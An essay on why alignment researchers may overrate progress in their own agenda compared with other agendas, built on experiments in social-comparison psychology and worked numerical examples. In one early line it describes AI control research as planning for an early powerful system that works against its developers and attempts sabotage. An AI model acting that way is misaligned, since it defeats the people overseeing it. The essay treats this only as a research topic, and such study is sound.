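# Why alignment researchers may overrate progress in their own research agenda

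## The claim and how it could be measured

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems much more capable than today's, and researchers are trying dozens of approaches. Researchers call each one a research agenda, and each has its own methods and its own account of how success would make AI safer.

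One public map of the field, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to the end of November 2025. Its compilers sorted about 800 papers, posts and other links into roughly 70 agendas. In *Methodology*, the page on how they did it, they concede that the unit is a loose one. Papers and organisations overlap, and what holds an agenda together may be similar methods, similar aims, or just the same leaders and collaborators. Four of the agendas give an idea of the spread:

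- **Pragmatic interpretability.** Researchers use lightweight tools for reading and steering a model's internal workings on concrete safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals, and give up on reverse-engineering the whole model.
- **AI control.** Researchers assume that an early powerful system may be working against them, and design procedures for getting useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.
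- **Debate.** Researchers have AI systems argue against each other, betting that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones.
- **Agent foundations.** Researchers look for exact mathematical and philosophical accounts of notions such as agency and decision-making, which a plan for aligning very capable systems might need.

A researcher who is good at one alignment agenda may not be good at the others, or even read their papers. Money and people still move between agendas, so somebody has to judge which ones are making progress. The researchers working on an agenda are the obvious people to ask, but they may overrate it compared with the alternatives.

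The phrase "compared with the alternatives" matters because people can judge correctly how well an agenda is doing and still be wrong about how well it is doing against the others. Most public statements about progress are absolute rather than comparative. For instance, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. That is a view about alignment as a whole, and one could accept it without any opinion on whether debate is ahead of control.

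Agreement about priorities doesn't settle the comparison either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports a high level of expert agreement on what the field should work on, but people who agree that a problem is urgent can still disagree about whose approach to it is working.

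### The argument

In what follows a specialist is someone who works on the agenda under judgement, and everyone else is an outsider to it. A control researcher is a specialist on control and an outsider to debate. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Specialists see their own agenda's gains in detail.
2. They see the gains of other agendas coarsely.
3. When someone asks them to compare, they answer mostly from what they see of their own.
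4. So they overrate their agenda's standing relative to the others.

Specialists can overrate their own agenda even if they are right about their own work. Suppose every agenda made ten real advances last year, and a debate researcher knows all ten of debate's but only three from each of the others. If she compares only the advances she knows of, debate looks more than three times as productive as any other agenda. But she could correct for how little she reads about the others and conclude that all the agendas made equal progress. Knowing less about other agendas is therefore not enough to produce the error. She also has to treat the advances she knows of as the only ones, which is why the claim depends mostly on the third premise.

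The first premise also supports the argument only if the extra detail specialists see is, on balance, flattering. Specialists see their failures in detail too, including experiments that came to nothing and results that nobody could reproduce, while outsiders mostly see the published successes. Closeness could conceivably make specialists gloomier about their agenda than a casual reader would be, which would reverse the effect.

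Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science and a pioneer in the statistical study of research, raised a version of this worry in *Science Since Babylon*, which first appeared in 1961. Price thought that one could no longer take working scientists' word for the importance of their own research, because they have their own needs to support and because, even in the ideal case, they can look only at "neighboring parts of the research front", since seeing the whole picture is not their business. The second reason matches the first two premises of the argument above, and it would apply even to a scientist with no career to protect.

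Funders have met the same difficulty. The National Research Council's *A Strategy for Assessing Science* (2007) came out of an attempt to help managers at the US National Institute on Aging compare lines of behavioural and social research. It lists several obstacles, including that different people hold the expertise for different fields, and that finding all of it in one person is "the exception rather than the rule".

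The 2025 review of alignment work is a small example of the problem. Its compilers were not specialists in most of what they covered and spent about two hours on each entry. To catch mistakes, they asked 50 technical researchers to take a quick look, focusing on their own areas of expertise. This was sensible, but it meant that most of the checking was done one area at a time. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, the company behind one of the listed agendas, pointed out that the titles given for its outputs did not match any real papers or posts. The reader could not tell how many other entries had the same error. The problem is unlikely to shrink, since the compilers estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year.

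### A premium for one's own agenda

To test the claim, one would ask people from several agendas to rate every agenda, including their own. Here is an invented example with three groups and a scale from 0 to 10. Group A works on agenda A, and so on.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C | Average the group gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Group B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Group C | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
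| **Average the agenda gets** | **6** | **6** | **6** | |

Subtracting outsiders' rating of an agenda from its specialists' rating gives a gap that mixes partiality toward one's own agenda with how generously each group rates agendas in general. The gap is 4.5 for agenda B (9 minus 4.5) and 1.5 for agenda C (7 minus 5.5), so group B looks three times as partial to its own work as group C. It is not, because part of the difference arises from group B rating every agenda generously and group C rating every agenda harshly.

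Subtracting each group's average from its ratings corrects for how generous the group is overall. Group A's 8, 5 and 5 become +2, −1 and −1. Group B's 6, 9 and 6 become −1, +2 and −1. Group C's 4, 4 and 7 become −1, −1 and +2. The own-agenda premium is how much higher specialists rate an agenda than outsiders do after this correction. In this example it is 3 for all three agendas, because every group rates its own agenda +2 and the others −1.

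It helps to see why the subtraction works. Suppose each rating is a sum of three parts:

rating = rater's generosity + agenda's perceived merit + premium (only if the agenda is the rater's own)

The subtraction removes each rater's generosity, which is the same in every rating that rater gives. Comparing specialists' and outsiders' ratings of the same agenda then removes merit, leaving the premium. The subtraction also explains the −1s, which needn't reflect disdain for other people's work. If a group lifts one of three agendas by 3 points, its own average rises by 1, and this alone pushes the other two agendas below it.

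Specialists can show a premium without thinking their own agenda is the best. If they rate a struggling agenda of their own at the average of their own ratings, and outsiders rate it 3 below the average of theirs, the premium is 3. Specialists can therefore sound modest about their work and still rate it far higher than others would.

If a survey asked only specialists, each about their own agenda, the ratings would be 8 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C, and B would rank first. But all three agendas average 6 when everybody rates everything. The ranking B, A, C reflects only the groups' generosity (7, 6 and 5), because each group adds the same 2 points to its own agenda. Asking more specialists would not help, because researchers can't separate merit from generosity and premium without outsider ratings.

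Opinion ratings are a poor measure of progress, but it isn't clear that counting research outputs would measure progress at all. The 2025 review lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal signals into parts that people can interpret, and six under debate. This difference doesn't establish that sparse coding made seven times as much progress. The compilers warn in *Methodology* that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. The National Research Council similarly cautions that publication and citation counts mainly reflect how scientists communicate and need not predict the value of what they find.

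Nobody seems to have published a table like the one above for alignment researchers. The closest evidence comes from technology forecasting. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examines two large surveys of experts about future technologies, one German from 1993 and one Austrian from 1998, in which the experts also rated their own knowledge. The more people said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Tichy attributes this to the experts' involvement in their subjects and their habit of underestimating how hard it is to develop a technology and get it adopted. Among those who gave themselves top marks for knowledge, the ones working in business were more optimistic than the ones in universities or public administration. Since all of them claimed to know the subject well, this suggests that something besides information affected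 their optimism, presumably their stake in the subject.

This is only suggestive. Saying that one knows a topic well is different from working on it, and a correlation between self-rated knowledge and optimism could also come from cheerful people who rate both themselves and every technology highly. Subtracting averages guards against that problem. Still, Tichy's advice that panels should mix top specialists with people who know the field less well carries over easily to alignment research.

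### Who is wrong?

A premium of 3 means that specialists and outsiders disagree about the same agenda, but it doesn't show which group is mistaken. Specialists may rate its progress too highly, perhaps for the reasons given above, or outsiders may rate it too low because they haven't read the work. Tichy calls the optimism of self-declared experts a bias, but the slope alone would look the same if less informed people were too pessimistic.

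The invented table allows a slightly stronger conclusion, because each group ranks its own agenda first. If they are all answering the same question, at most one of them can have the order right. Suppose it turns out years later that agenda A deserved an 8 and the other two a 5. Group A was then right about everything, and rated its own agenda higher because it knew better. But if all three deserved a 6, every group was wrong in its own favour. The same nine numbers are consistent with both cases, so we would need later outcomes to tell which is true.

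Those outcomes may be slow to arrive in alignment because much of the work is meant for systems more capable than the ones researchers can test today. Researchers can report steady gains for years before anyone learns whether those gains carry over. Until then, nobody's forecast deserves much automatic trust, including a specialist's forecast from the details of the case (the "inside view"). The National Research Council cites compendia of failed expert predictions about science and technology, and starts from the premise that there is no science of predicting the future of science.

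The groups may also be answering different questions. Different fields produce different kinds of benefit, as the National Research Council notes, and people won't all agree on what each kind is worth. A control researcher might care most about getting safely through the next few years, and someone in agent foundations about what happens after that. Each could rate their own agenda higher without making a factual mistake. A survey can reduce this problem, though probably not remove it, by setting a single standard, such as how likely each agenda is to produce a method that developers rely on by a given year.

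### Overrating is not hype

The claim is that alignment researchers may overrate their progress in what they actually believe, not just in what they say publicly. Hype is overstating progress in public without believing it. A researcher who tells a funder that the agenda is close to a breakthrough, but tells friends that it is stuck, is hyping it and may be judging it accurately.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether researchers sincerely overrate their work or knowingly overstate its value. *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that it is easy to find reasons why a line of alignment research matters, because the future could go in many ways and researchers can focus on the scenarios that suit them. One example is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project to let language models browse the internet. The author remembers hearing it justified as alignment work, roughly on the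 grounds that a model which can look things up will be more honest. That was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The author is a severe critic of this period, and the reasoning may well have been sincere. *What just happened?* complains partly that the community never established who was reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion and who was "just straightforwardly lying".

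Motivated reasoning counts as overrating, even if it looks like salesmanship from outside, because people who talk themselves into a convenient belief do hold it. Price's remark about scientists supporting their own needs could describe either sincere overrating or salesmanship. To tell them apart, surveys should be anonymous and separate from any funding decision. If researchers rate their own agenda more highly only in grant applications and press releases, that is probably hype. If they also do so in private answers, sincere belief is the more likely explanation, though even anonymous respondents may guess that funders will read the averages and shade their answers accordingly.

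## Why comparisons lean on one's own side

Specialists could sincerely overrate their own agenda even if they had no wish to think well of it. When people compare themselves with others, they tend to think mostly about themselves, a tendency psychologists call differential weighting. This would give the argument its third premise, that specialists answer comparative questions mostly from what they see of their own work.

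The usual explanation for people thinking they are better than average is that they want to think so. Chambers and Windschitl (2004), in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, reviewed the evidence and argued that ordinary limits on how people process information could produce the effect on their own. A simple formula describes the idea:

C = a·S − b·O

Here S is how well people think they are doing, O is how well they think the others are doing, and C is how well they think they compare with the others. S and O are zero for a middling performance, positive for a better one and negative for a worse one. The weights a (on S) and b (on O) are equal in a fair comparison, while under differential weighting a is larger than b.

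Suppose two teams each give their own performance a weight a of 0.8 and their rival's a weight b of 0.2, and both teams judge each performance accurately. If both are doing well, at +3, a fair comparison would give zero, but each team gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = +1.8 and thinks it is ahead. If both are doing badly, at −3, each gets −1.8 and thinks it is behind.

Rearranging the formula shows where the error comes from:

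C = ½(a + b)·(S − O) + ½(a − b)·(S + O)

The part with S − O is a fair comparison. The part with S + O is the error, which is zero if a equals b and otherwise depends on how well the two sides are doing combined. Differential weighting therefore makes everyone feel ahead when both sides are doing well and behind when both are doing badly.

### Homes, islands and speeding tickets

Much of the evidence that a is larger than b comes from path analyses, which use regression. Researchers ask people how they are doing, how others are doing, and how the two compare. They then estimate how closely the comparison follows each separate judgement, holding the other fixed. If people compared fairly, the two links would be equally strong and opposite in sign.

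Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, asked 50 students about 28 things that might happen to them. When the students compared their own chances with the average classmate's, their answers correlated at 0.66 with their estimates of their own chances and only −0.15 with their estimates of the classmate's. They gave the classmate's chances some weight, but not much.

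Half of the events were common and half were rare. The students thought they were more likely than average to own a home and less likely than average to own an island. Wishful thinking could explain their answer about the home, but they also thought they were more likely than average to get a speeding ticket and to have their heart broken before age 40. Presumably they noticed that their own chance of a speeding ticket was high, but gave too little thought to everyone else's chance, which was also high. The answers went in the predicted direction for 27 of the 28 events, although the pessimism about the seven common misfortunes was weak, and statistically significant for only two of them.

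Skills show the same pattern. In 1999 Justin Kruger found that people rate themselves above average at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, and below average at hard ones, such as computer programming. Korbmacher and colleagues replicated the result in 2022 with 756 online workers in the US.

### Grades, trivia and poker

If people neglect their competitors, anything that makes a contest easier for everyone should make everyone more confident of winning, even though it can't improve everyone's chances. Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, tested this prediction in six experiments with students.

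In the first experiment, 46 students imagined taking a course in which fixed shares of the class would get each grade. Some read that the whole class had lost its review sessions before the final exam. They rated their likelihood of getting a B or better at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 for students who read nothing extra. Others read that the professor had dropped a unit and added review time. They rated their likelihood at 5.6, but the increase was not statistically significant.

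In the second experiment, 89 students judged how various events would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of a class. Seventy thought a graduate-level exam would hurt their chances, and two thought it would help. Forty-five said it would help them if the instructor added 10 points to everyone's final score, even though this would leave the ranking unchanged.

The third experiment used a real contest instead of imagined courses. Before playing a trivia game in pairs, fifty students estimated their chances of beating their opponent in each of 30 categories. Every category would have one winner, so the estimates should have averaged 50%. Among students who answered in percentages, the estimates averaged 63% for easy categories and 19% for hard ones. The average was 70% for fast food chains and 7% for home insurance. All 50 students were more confident about the easy categories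 than the hard ones.

A fourth experiment, with 160 students, helps to explain the error. This time the students also rated how much they and their opponent knew about each category, from 1 to 7. Their ratings of themselves fell from 4.9 in the easy categories to 2.1 in the hard ones, and their ratings of their opponent fell from 5.0 to 2.5. They realised that the hard categories were hard for both players, but their estimates of their own chances still fell from 55% to 25%.

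Those percentages come from half of the students. The other half estimated their opponent's chances, and gave 48% for easy categories and 57% for hard ones. They still seemed to be reasoning from their own knowledge ("I know nothing about this, so she'll win"), but the gap between easy and hard categories was 9 points rather than 30. The researchers concluded that people give extra weight to themselves (egocentrism) and to whoever the question is about (focalism). If this carries over to alignment, specialists will answer differently when asked whether their agenda is ahead of the others than when asked whether the others are ahead of theirs.

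How well people know their rivals also matters. In the fifth experiment, 54 students imagined playing against either a stranger or a friend. Against a stranger, they put their chances of winning at 62% in easy categories and 31% in hard ones. Against a friend, they put them at 56% and 45%, so the gap between easy and hard categories shrank by about two thirds. Alignment is a small field, and a specialist who has lunch with people from other agendas may judge more like the students who imagined a friend.

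In the last experiment, 97 students played hands of poker in small groups, with and without wild cards, which can stand in for any other card. Every player was equally likely to be dealt a wild card, but players bet 23% to 29% more chips when wild cards were in play. They bet more even in the opening round, before they had looked at their hands.

These effects are large and consistent, but they come from students in brief contests. Alignment researchers have years to think about how a difficulty affects everybody else, and Windschitl, Kruger and Simms suspect that a new circumstance sways people less as time passes. But they also suspect that people find it harder to take many competitors into account than one, and a specialist has to compare one agenda with dozens.

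### Two imagined researchers

An interpretability researcher might have experiments that work every month, while a theorist in agent foundations might have been stuck on the same problem for years. In this example, the interpretability researcher is at +3, the theorist is at −3, and both use the earlier weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Who compares | With whom | Fair comparison | Lopsided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
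| Interpretability researcher (+3) | An agenda doing equally well (+3) | 0 | +1.8 |
| Theorist (−3) | An agenda equally stuck (−3) | 0 | −1.8 |
| Interpretability researcher (+3) | The theorist's agenda (−3) | +3 | +3 |
| Theorist (−3) | The interpretability researcher's agenda (+3) | −3 | −3 |

(The fair comparison gives each side a weight of 0.5, which is the average of 0.8 and 0.2.)

A researcher whose agenda is doing well overrates it against others that are also doing well, while a researcher whose agenda is stuck underrates it against others that are also stuck. When these two compare their agendas with each other, both judge correctly because the progress scores for one's own agenda (S) and the other agenda (O) add up to zero, which cancels the error.

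Differential weighting predicts that people will overrate their own agenda when most people make gains easily, and underrate it when almost nobody makes any. If every agenda in a field were stuck, many researchers could each believe that the others were making progress.

The same person could make both errors, depending on the question. If someone asks alignment researchers how their agenda's progress last year compares with that of other agendas, most will have some progress to think of, and most may answer "above average". If the question is whether their agenda is more likely than others to align systems far more capable than people, success may look improbable for any agenda, much like owning an island, and most may answer "below average". Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers both questions, so this is an extrapolation from students, but it would be easy to test.

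A survey that scores each agenda separately could miss much of this. When Kruger and Burrus subtracted students' estimates for the average classmate from their estimates for themselves, the pessimism about common misfortunes disappeared. They think this is because separate questions force people to consider the other side of the comparison. The own-agenda premium also comes from separate ratings, so specialists could show a small premium and still give lopsided answers when a funder asks how their agenda compares with the rest. A good survey would ask for both separate ratings and a direct comparison.

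### Is the problem in the questions?

Some of the evidence for differential weighting may come from how psychologists ask their questions. In *When good = better than average*, Moore (2007) points out a flaw in many path analyses. Suppose everyone who took a quiz knows that the average score was 6. They all give the same estimate of the others' scores, so their comparisons vary only with their estimates of their own, even if they all give both scores equal weight.

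Vague scales cause a different problem. People who rate their chess from "very bad" to "very good" have to decide what counts as good, and the natural standard is other players. If they use it, their supposedly absolute rating is already a comparison, which would explain why it agrees with their answer to the comparative question. People who did well may also make the reverse mistake and tick "above average" because it sounds like "well".

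Moore gave 139 students either an easy or a hard quiz and asked how they had done relative to others. The quiz's difficulty accounted for about 29% of the variation in answers when students rated themselves on a scale from "well below average" to "well above average", but only about 14% when they estimated what percentage of people had scored below them.

In another of his experiments, people compared two strangers whose scores they could see, either 8 and 9 out of 10 or 1 and 2. One stranger beat the other by as much as the other lost, so the two ratings should have averaged 4, the midpoint of the scale. With labels such as "much better", they averaged 4.27 for the high scorers and 3.96 for the low scorers. With labels such as "3 points better", the averages were 4.03 and 3.97, a difference that was not statistically significant. People had no pride at stake and didn't lack information,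 so they seem to have been confusing "good" with "better".

In *Judgments of Performance*, Burson and Klayman (2005) found that the imbalance is much smaller when people predict a concrete result than when they judge their general skill, and when they have already tried the task.

These objections shrink the effect without removing it. It still appears on precise scales, such as a percentage chance of winning or a number of poker chips. In a second study by Kruger and Burrus, students estimated their own and other people's chances separately as open percentages, which are hard to read as comparisons. Their comparative answers still followed their own chances (0.56) far more than other people's (−0.10). Some of the remaining effect may be due to differential information, the rival account that Moore and Small (2007) favour. On this account, people know less about others than about themselves,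 so they guess that others are closer to the middle.

In alignment, questions like "how promising is your agenda compared with others?" deserve suspicion, because a researcher who has had a good year may answer "very" and mean only that the year went well. Funders and new researchers often ask such vague questions, and the answer can mislead them whether or not the person answering holds a mistaken belief.

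### Telling people to consider the competition

Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, tried to correct the error by warning people about it. They also asked how much weight people should give their competitors. It can be sensible to give a competitor less weight than oneself when one knows almost nothing about them, because the estimate of the competitor is then mostly noise.

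Pairs of students did trivia quizzes or had 30 seconds to list things such as planets or cheeses. They then estimated both players' scores and their own chances of winning each category. The researchers described the estimated chances with a more careful formula than the one above:

P = λ · S/(S + O) + (1 − λ) · S/(S + K)

P is a player's estimated chance of winning, S and O are the scores that players expect for themselves and their opponent, and K is a player's own usual score. Players compare their expected score only with their opponent's if λ is 1, and only with their own usual score if λ is 0. Suppose two players usually score 3 points, but in an easy category each expects both of them to score 6. With λ at 0.22, the average for trivia players who had received no warning, each would put their chance of winning at 63%.

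Because the researchers knew who had won, they could also calculate which λ would have predicted the results best. For trivia against a stranger, the best value was 0.34, not reliably different from the 0.22 that players used. In the listing contests, where players had a better idea of their opponents' strengths, the best value was 0.73 and players used 0.33. In a version where players first heard each other say how good they would be at each category, the best value was 0.84 and they used 0.57. People did pay more attention to opponents they knew more about, but the increase was much smaller than it should have been.

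As a remedy, some of the students estimated both scores before giving their chances of winning and read a strongly worded warning that most people neglect their competitor. The table's middle columns show the average correlation between confidence and the easiness of a category, which should not have affected confidence. The last two columns show the average correlation between confidence and actual wins.

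| Contest | Easiness and confidence, no warning | Easiness and confidence, warning | Confidence and winning, no warning | Confidence and winning, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Listing | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Listing, after hearing the opponent | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

In the first two contests, the warning made students less overconfident about easy categories and less pessimistic about hard ones. It did not make them better at predicting which categories they would win, and the small declines in the last column are not statistically significant. Windschitl, Rose and colleagues suspect that the students corrected crudely. They stopped neglecting their opponents, but they also stopped giving less weight to uncertain guesses about them, which had been sensible.

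If alignment researchers responded in the same way, a warning might stop ten thriving groups from all believing they were ahead, without helping them work out which one was. Students who had heard their opponent's self-assessment did get better at estimating the gap between their scores (a correlation of 0.69 with the real gap, against 0.49 for those who had not). Specialists who want to know how their agenda compares would probably learn more by talking to people working on other agendas than by reminding themselves to be modest. But researchers have more reason to oversell their agenda than the students had to exaggerate their knowledge.

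## Knowing more about one's own work than about others'

Specialists could weigh every agenda fairly and still misjudge how their own compares, because they know more about it than about the others. Moore and Small argue in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* that this explains much of what looks like vanity or self-absorption. A student who knows every answer on a test should guess that she is above average. The test was probably easy, so the other students probably did well too, but they can't all have got everything right. By the same reasoning, a student who knows none of the answers should guess that he is below average.

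The differential information account predicts the same pattern as differential weighting. But the error arises earlier, when people estimate how others did, so it should appear even if they rate themselves and others separately.

### Filling the gaps with an average

Suppose that alignment agendas typically make 10 units of progress a year, with a variance of 4, so that most of them land between 8 and 12. Researchers see their own agenda's progress with a small error (a variance of 1) and everyone else's with a large one (a variance of 12). A sensible estimate starts from the typical figure and moves only part of the way towards what the researcher has seen:

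estimate = 10 + w × (observed progress − 10), where w = 4/(4 + error variance)

The weight w is 4/5 for a researcher's own agenda and 1/4 for any other. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Here is what happens if every agenda makes the same progress:

| True progress of every agenda | Average estimate of one's own | Average estimate of the others | Apparent lead |
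|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13.2 | 11 | +2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 9 | −2.2 |

Each estimate is reasonable given what the researcher knows, but every group believes it is ahead of the others in the good year and behind them in the bad year. In the good year, the groups also slightly underestimate their own progress (13.2 instead of 14), so a specialist can underestimate her agenda's progress while still overrating it relative to other agendas.

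A "good year" here means one that is better than researchers expected. If they got used to 14 units a year, they would start from 14 instead of 10, and the apparent lead would disappear. Knowing more about their own work therefore can't explain why researchers would permanently rate their own agenda's progress higher, unless their expectations keep lagging behind, as could happen in a field that keeps speeding up.

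A careful researcher would also treat her own results as evidence about everyone else's. If her experiments went well because this year's models were easier to study, other people's experiments probably went well too. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) allows for this by splitting each person's result into a shared part and an individual part. If half of the variance in the example comes from shared causes, the estimates in the good year become about 13.3 and 12.1. The apparent lead falls from 2.2 units to 1.2 but doesn't disappear, because she can't tell how much of her success was shared.

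### Quizzes and photographs

Moore and Small first tested their account on 255 people, mostly students, who took either an easy or a hard ten-question trivia quiz. In the easy version, they had to say which country Berlin is the capital of, and in the hard version, they had to name the capital of Azerbaijan. Before the quiz, people expected to score about the same as others. After the easy version, on which the average score was 8.53, they estimated 8.26 for themselves and 8.05 for others, a gap that just missed statistical significance. After the hard version, on which the average was 1.39, they estimated 2.62 for themselves and 3.54 for others.

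People still gave others too little weight. Given how much the estimates varied, they should have given others about 80% of the weight they gave themselves. They gave others 74% when estimating the difference in points, but only 39% when using a vague scale from "well below average" to "well above average". So when people estimated the difference in points, most of the error came from the estimates themselves rather than from the weighting.

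For the second experiment, Moore and Small chose a task that people could finish without knowing how well they had done. They showed 251 students photographs of ten people and asked them to guess each person's weight, to within 30 pounds in the easy version and 4 pounds in the hard one. They then told a third of the students their own score, told another third the average score of 330 earlier participants, and gave the rest no scores. The table shows the scores out of ten that the students then estimated.

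| What students learned | Easy: own score | Easy: others' average | Hard: own score | Hard: others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.33 | 6.31 | 5.28 | 5.44 |
| Their own score | 8.00 | 6.85 | 2.94 | 3.66 |
| Others' average | 8.38 | 7.90 | 3.31 | 2.85 |

The students also estimated how many points above or below average they were. Moore and Small combined these answers into one index, which is positive if people feel ahead on the easy version and behind on the hard one. The index was 0.40 for students who had learned no scores. Learning their own score roughly tripled it to 1.27, while learning the average made it negative, at −0.29. A specialist who learns more about her own agenda but nothing more about others might therefore get worse at judging how it compares with them.

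One group of students didn't behave as the account predicts. After learning that others had done very well on the easy version, they should have suspected that they were behind, but they still estimated that they were about half a point ahead. Moore and Small attribute this to wishful thinking, which has the most influence when people know how others did but not how they did themselves. Wishful thinking can easily affect alignment researchers too, since much of their research can only be shown to work on systems that don't exist yet.

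To remove vanity as a factor, Moore and Small asked 113 people to compare two strangers who had taken the same quiz. Each person saw only one stranger's answers. On the easy quiz, people rated the stranger whose answers they had seen higher, by 0.66 points when the question was about that stranger and by 1.21 when it was about the other one. On the hard quiz, they rated that stranger slightly lower. So the effect doesn't require attachment to the work. A grant-maker who follows one agenda closely could overrate it in a good year just as its specialists do.

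To check whether practice helps, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes each and, after every quiz, showed them their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes, the students underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points but overestimated their standing relative to the other person by 0.48. On hard quizzes, they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 and underestimated their standing by 1.36. The errors in standing did not shrink over the 18 rounds, which makes sense if each quiz was a new surprise. This suggests that learning how other agendas did last year won't help researchers much in judging how those agendas are doing now.

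### Learning about the other side

It can be sensible for people to give less weight to a rival they know little about, as the trivia contests between strangers showed. Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008) call this rational discounting in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*. They ran three studies to test whether it weakens as people learn more about the rival.

In the first study, 35 students compared how often they and the typical student did 40 things, on a scale from −4 to +4. They thought they did common private things, such as thinking about a loved one, more than the typical student (+1.23). For common things that anyone can see, such as wearing jeans, the figure was about half as large (+0.65). They thought they did rare things less than the typical student, and the average was the same for private and public ones (−0.91).

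In the second study, 32 students predicted a trivia contest between someone they knew from high school and the stranger sitting next to them. They gave the acquaintance a 62% chance of winning in easy categories and 45% in hard ones. In a follow-up, some students estimated the stranger's chances instead. The pattern weakened even though nobody had learned anything new about either contestant, so attention evidently matters as well as knowledge.

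The third study comes closest to a specialist's position. Kruger and colleagues had 150 students play generals about to fight each other, and showed each student ratings for ten features of their own army, such as its bombers or supplies. Some students also saw ten ratings for the enemy, while others saw only one. The two armies were either both strong in everything or both weak in everything, and the enemy's single rating always matched the average of the student's own ten. Students who saw one rating therefore had less evidence about the enemy, but that evidence indicated an army as good as their own.

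| | Both armies strong | Both armies weak |
|---|---|---|
| One rating for the enemy | 67% | 54% |
| Ten ratings for the enemy | 52% | 57% |

These are the students' average estimates of their own chance of winning. When they had one rating for the enemy, they were more confident if both armies were strong. When they had ten, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and if anything it was reversed. Equal knowledge of the two armies removed the error here, whereas more knowledge only reduced it in the first study.

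In a survey of alignment researchers, shrinkage (moving uncertain estimates toward the average) would widen the gap between how they rate their own agenda and how they rate others'. Rational discounting (giving less weight to less reliable information) might appear only when they compare agendas directly. Kruger and colleagues found evidence of both. In their first two studies, separate ratings did not show the pattern found in direct comparisons. In a war game they did, and students who had seen one rating of a strong enemy army rated their own army 1.88 points higher than the enemy's on a ten-point scale.

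### Runners who misjudged themselves

A study of a mountain race by Isabelle Engeler and Gerald Häubl (2021) gives a reason to doubt that people overrate their standing because they underrate others, and that learning about others would correct the error. They asked 966 runners to predict both their own finishing time and the average for the race, and compared the predictions with the official times. According to Research2Reality, a science news site, 81% of the 48% who predicted that they would beat the average were right, as were 73% of the 52% who predicted that they would be slower than average.

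Runners who wrongly expected to beat the average had mainly misjudged their own time, according to IESE Insight's *Overconfident?*, an article from Engeler's business school. Those who wrongly expected to be slower than average were fairly accurate about themselves but overestimated everyone else. The University of Alberta's *Predicting One's Performance* reports that Engeler and Häubl also reanalysed Moore and Small's data and found support for the same asymmetry.

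If alignment researchers resemble these runners, reading about other agendas would mostly help those who underrate their own, while those who overrate it would need a more accurate view of their own work. The comparison is loose, though, because a runner who twists an ankle halfway up a mountain counts as having misjudged herself, and any group selected for failed predictions will include some people who were just unlucky. The runners were also predicting a race they hadn't yet run, while Moore and Small's students were mostly judging a test they had just taken. Predicting whether an alignment agenda will eventually work is more like predicting the race, and assessing what it achieved last year is more like judging the test.

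### Everyone else's failures

Researchers see a biased sample of other agendas' results, because scientists publish what worked far more readily than what didn't. The shrinkage example leaves this out by treating their information as limited but unbiased. Suppose that every agenda ran 20 experiments and 8 of them worked. A specialist knows about all 20 of her own, but from another agenda she sees only 6 of the successes and 1 of the 12 failures. She may feel ahead if she counts successes, because her agenda leads by 8 to 6, but behind if she compares success rates, because hers is 40% and the other appears to be about 86%.

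There is good evidence that people share their failures less than their successes. *Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) found this in five studies with 1,238 participants, even when the failures contained more information. The audience doesn't seem to correct for this. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) found that people underestimate how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. For example, people think one weapon gets past airport security for every five that do. These studies didn't look at scientists judging rival research programmes, but a scientist reading another field's papers is in much the same position.

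People also notice their own difficulties more than their advantages. *The way I see it* (Lewis, 2017) summarises seven studies by Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich, who compare difficulties to headwinds that a cyclist has to fight and advantages to tailwinds that she soon forgets. In one study, academics thought they had a harder time with journal reviewers, grant panels and tenure committees than people in other subdisciplines did. *The Privileges We Do and Do Not See* (Smith, Davidai and Gilovich, 2025) adds that when people do notice their advantages, they mostly think of help from others and overlook their circumstances.

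Knowing more about her own work could bias a specialist's judgement in either direction. She might remember every obstacle and think her agenda is doing badly, or she might think it is doing remarkably well considering how unfairly reviewers and funders have treated it. An interpretability researcher might credit her good year to a generous colleague and forget that cheaper computing helped every other agenda too, in which case she would underestimate the others' progress.

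Evidence that researchers mostly see gains when they look at their own work is harder to find. Moore and Small build on the psychologist Klaus Fiedler's point that people see more of their own behaviour than of anyone else's. Since most behaviour is decent, they see more of their own good deeds and conclude that they are nicer than others. Moore and Small add that, by the same logic, people should think they are worse than others where failure is more common than success. Most experiments in a young field probably fail, so researchers could well be discouraged by seeing their own work up close. They might still remember their successes better or explain their failures away, but the error would then come from something other than how much information they have.

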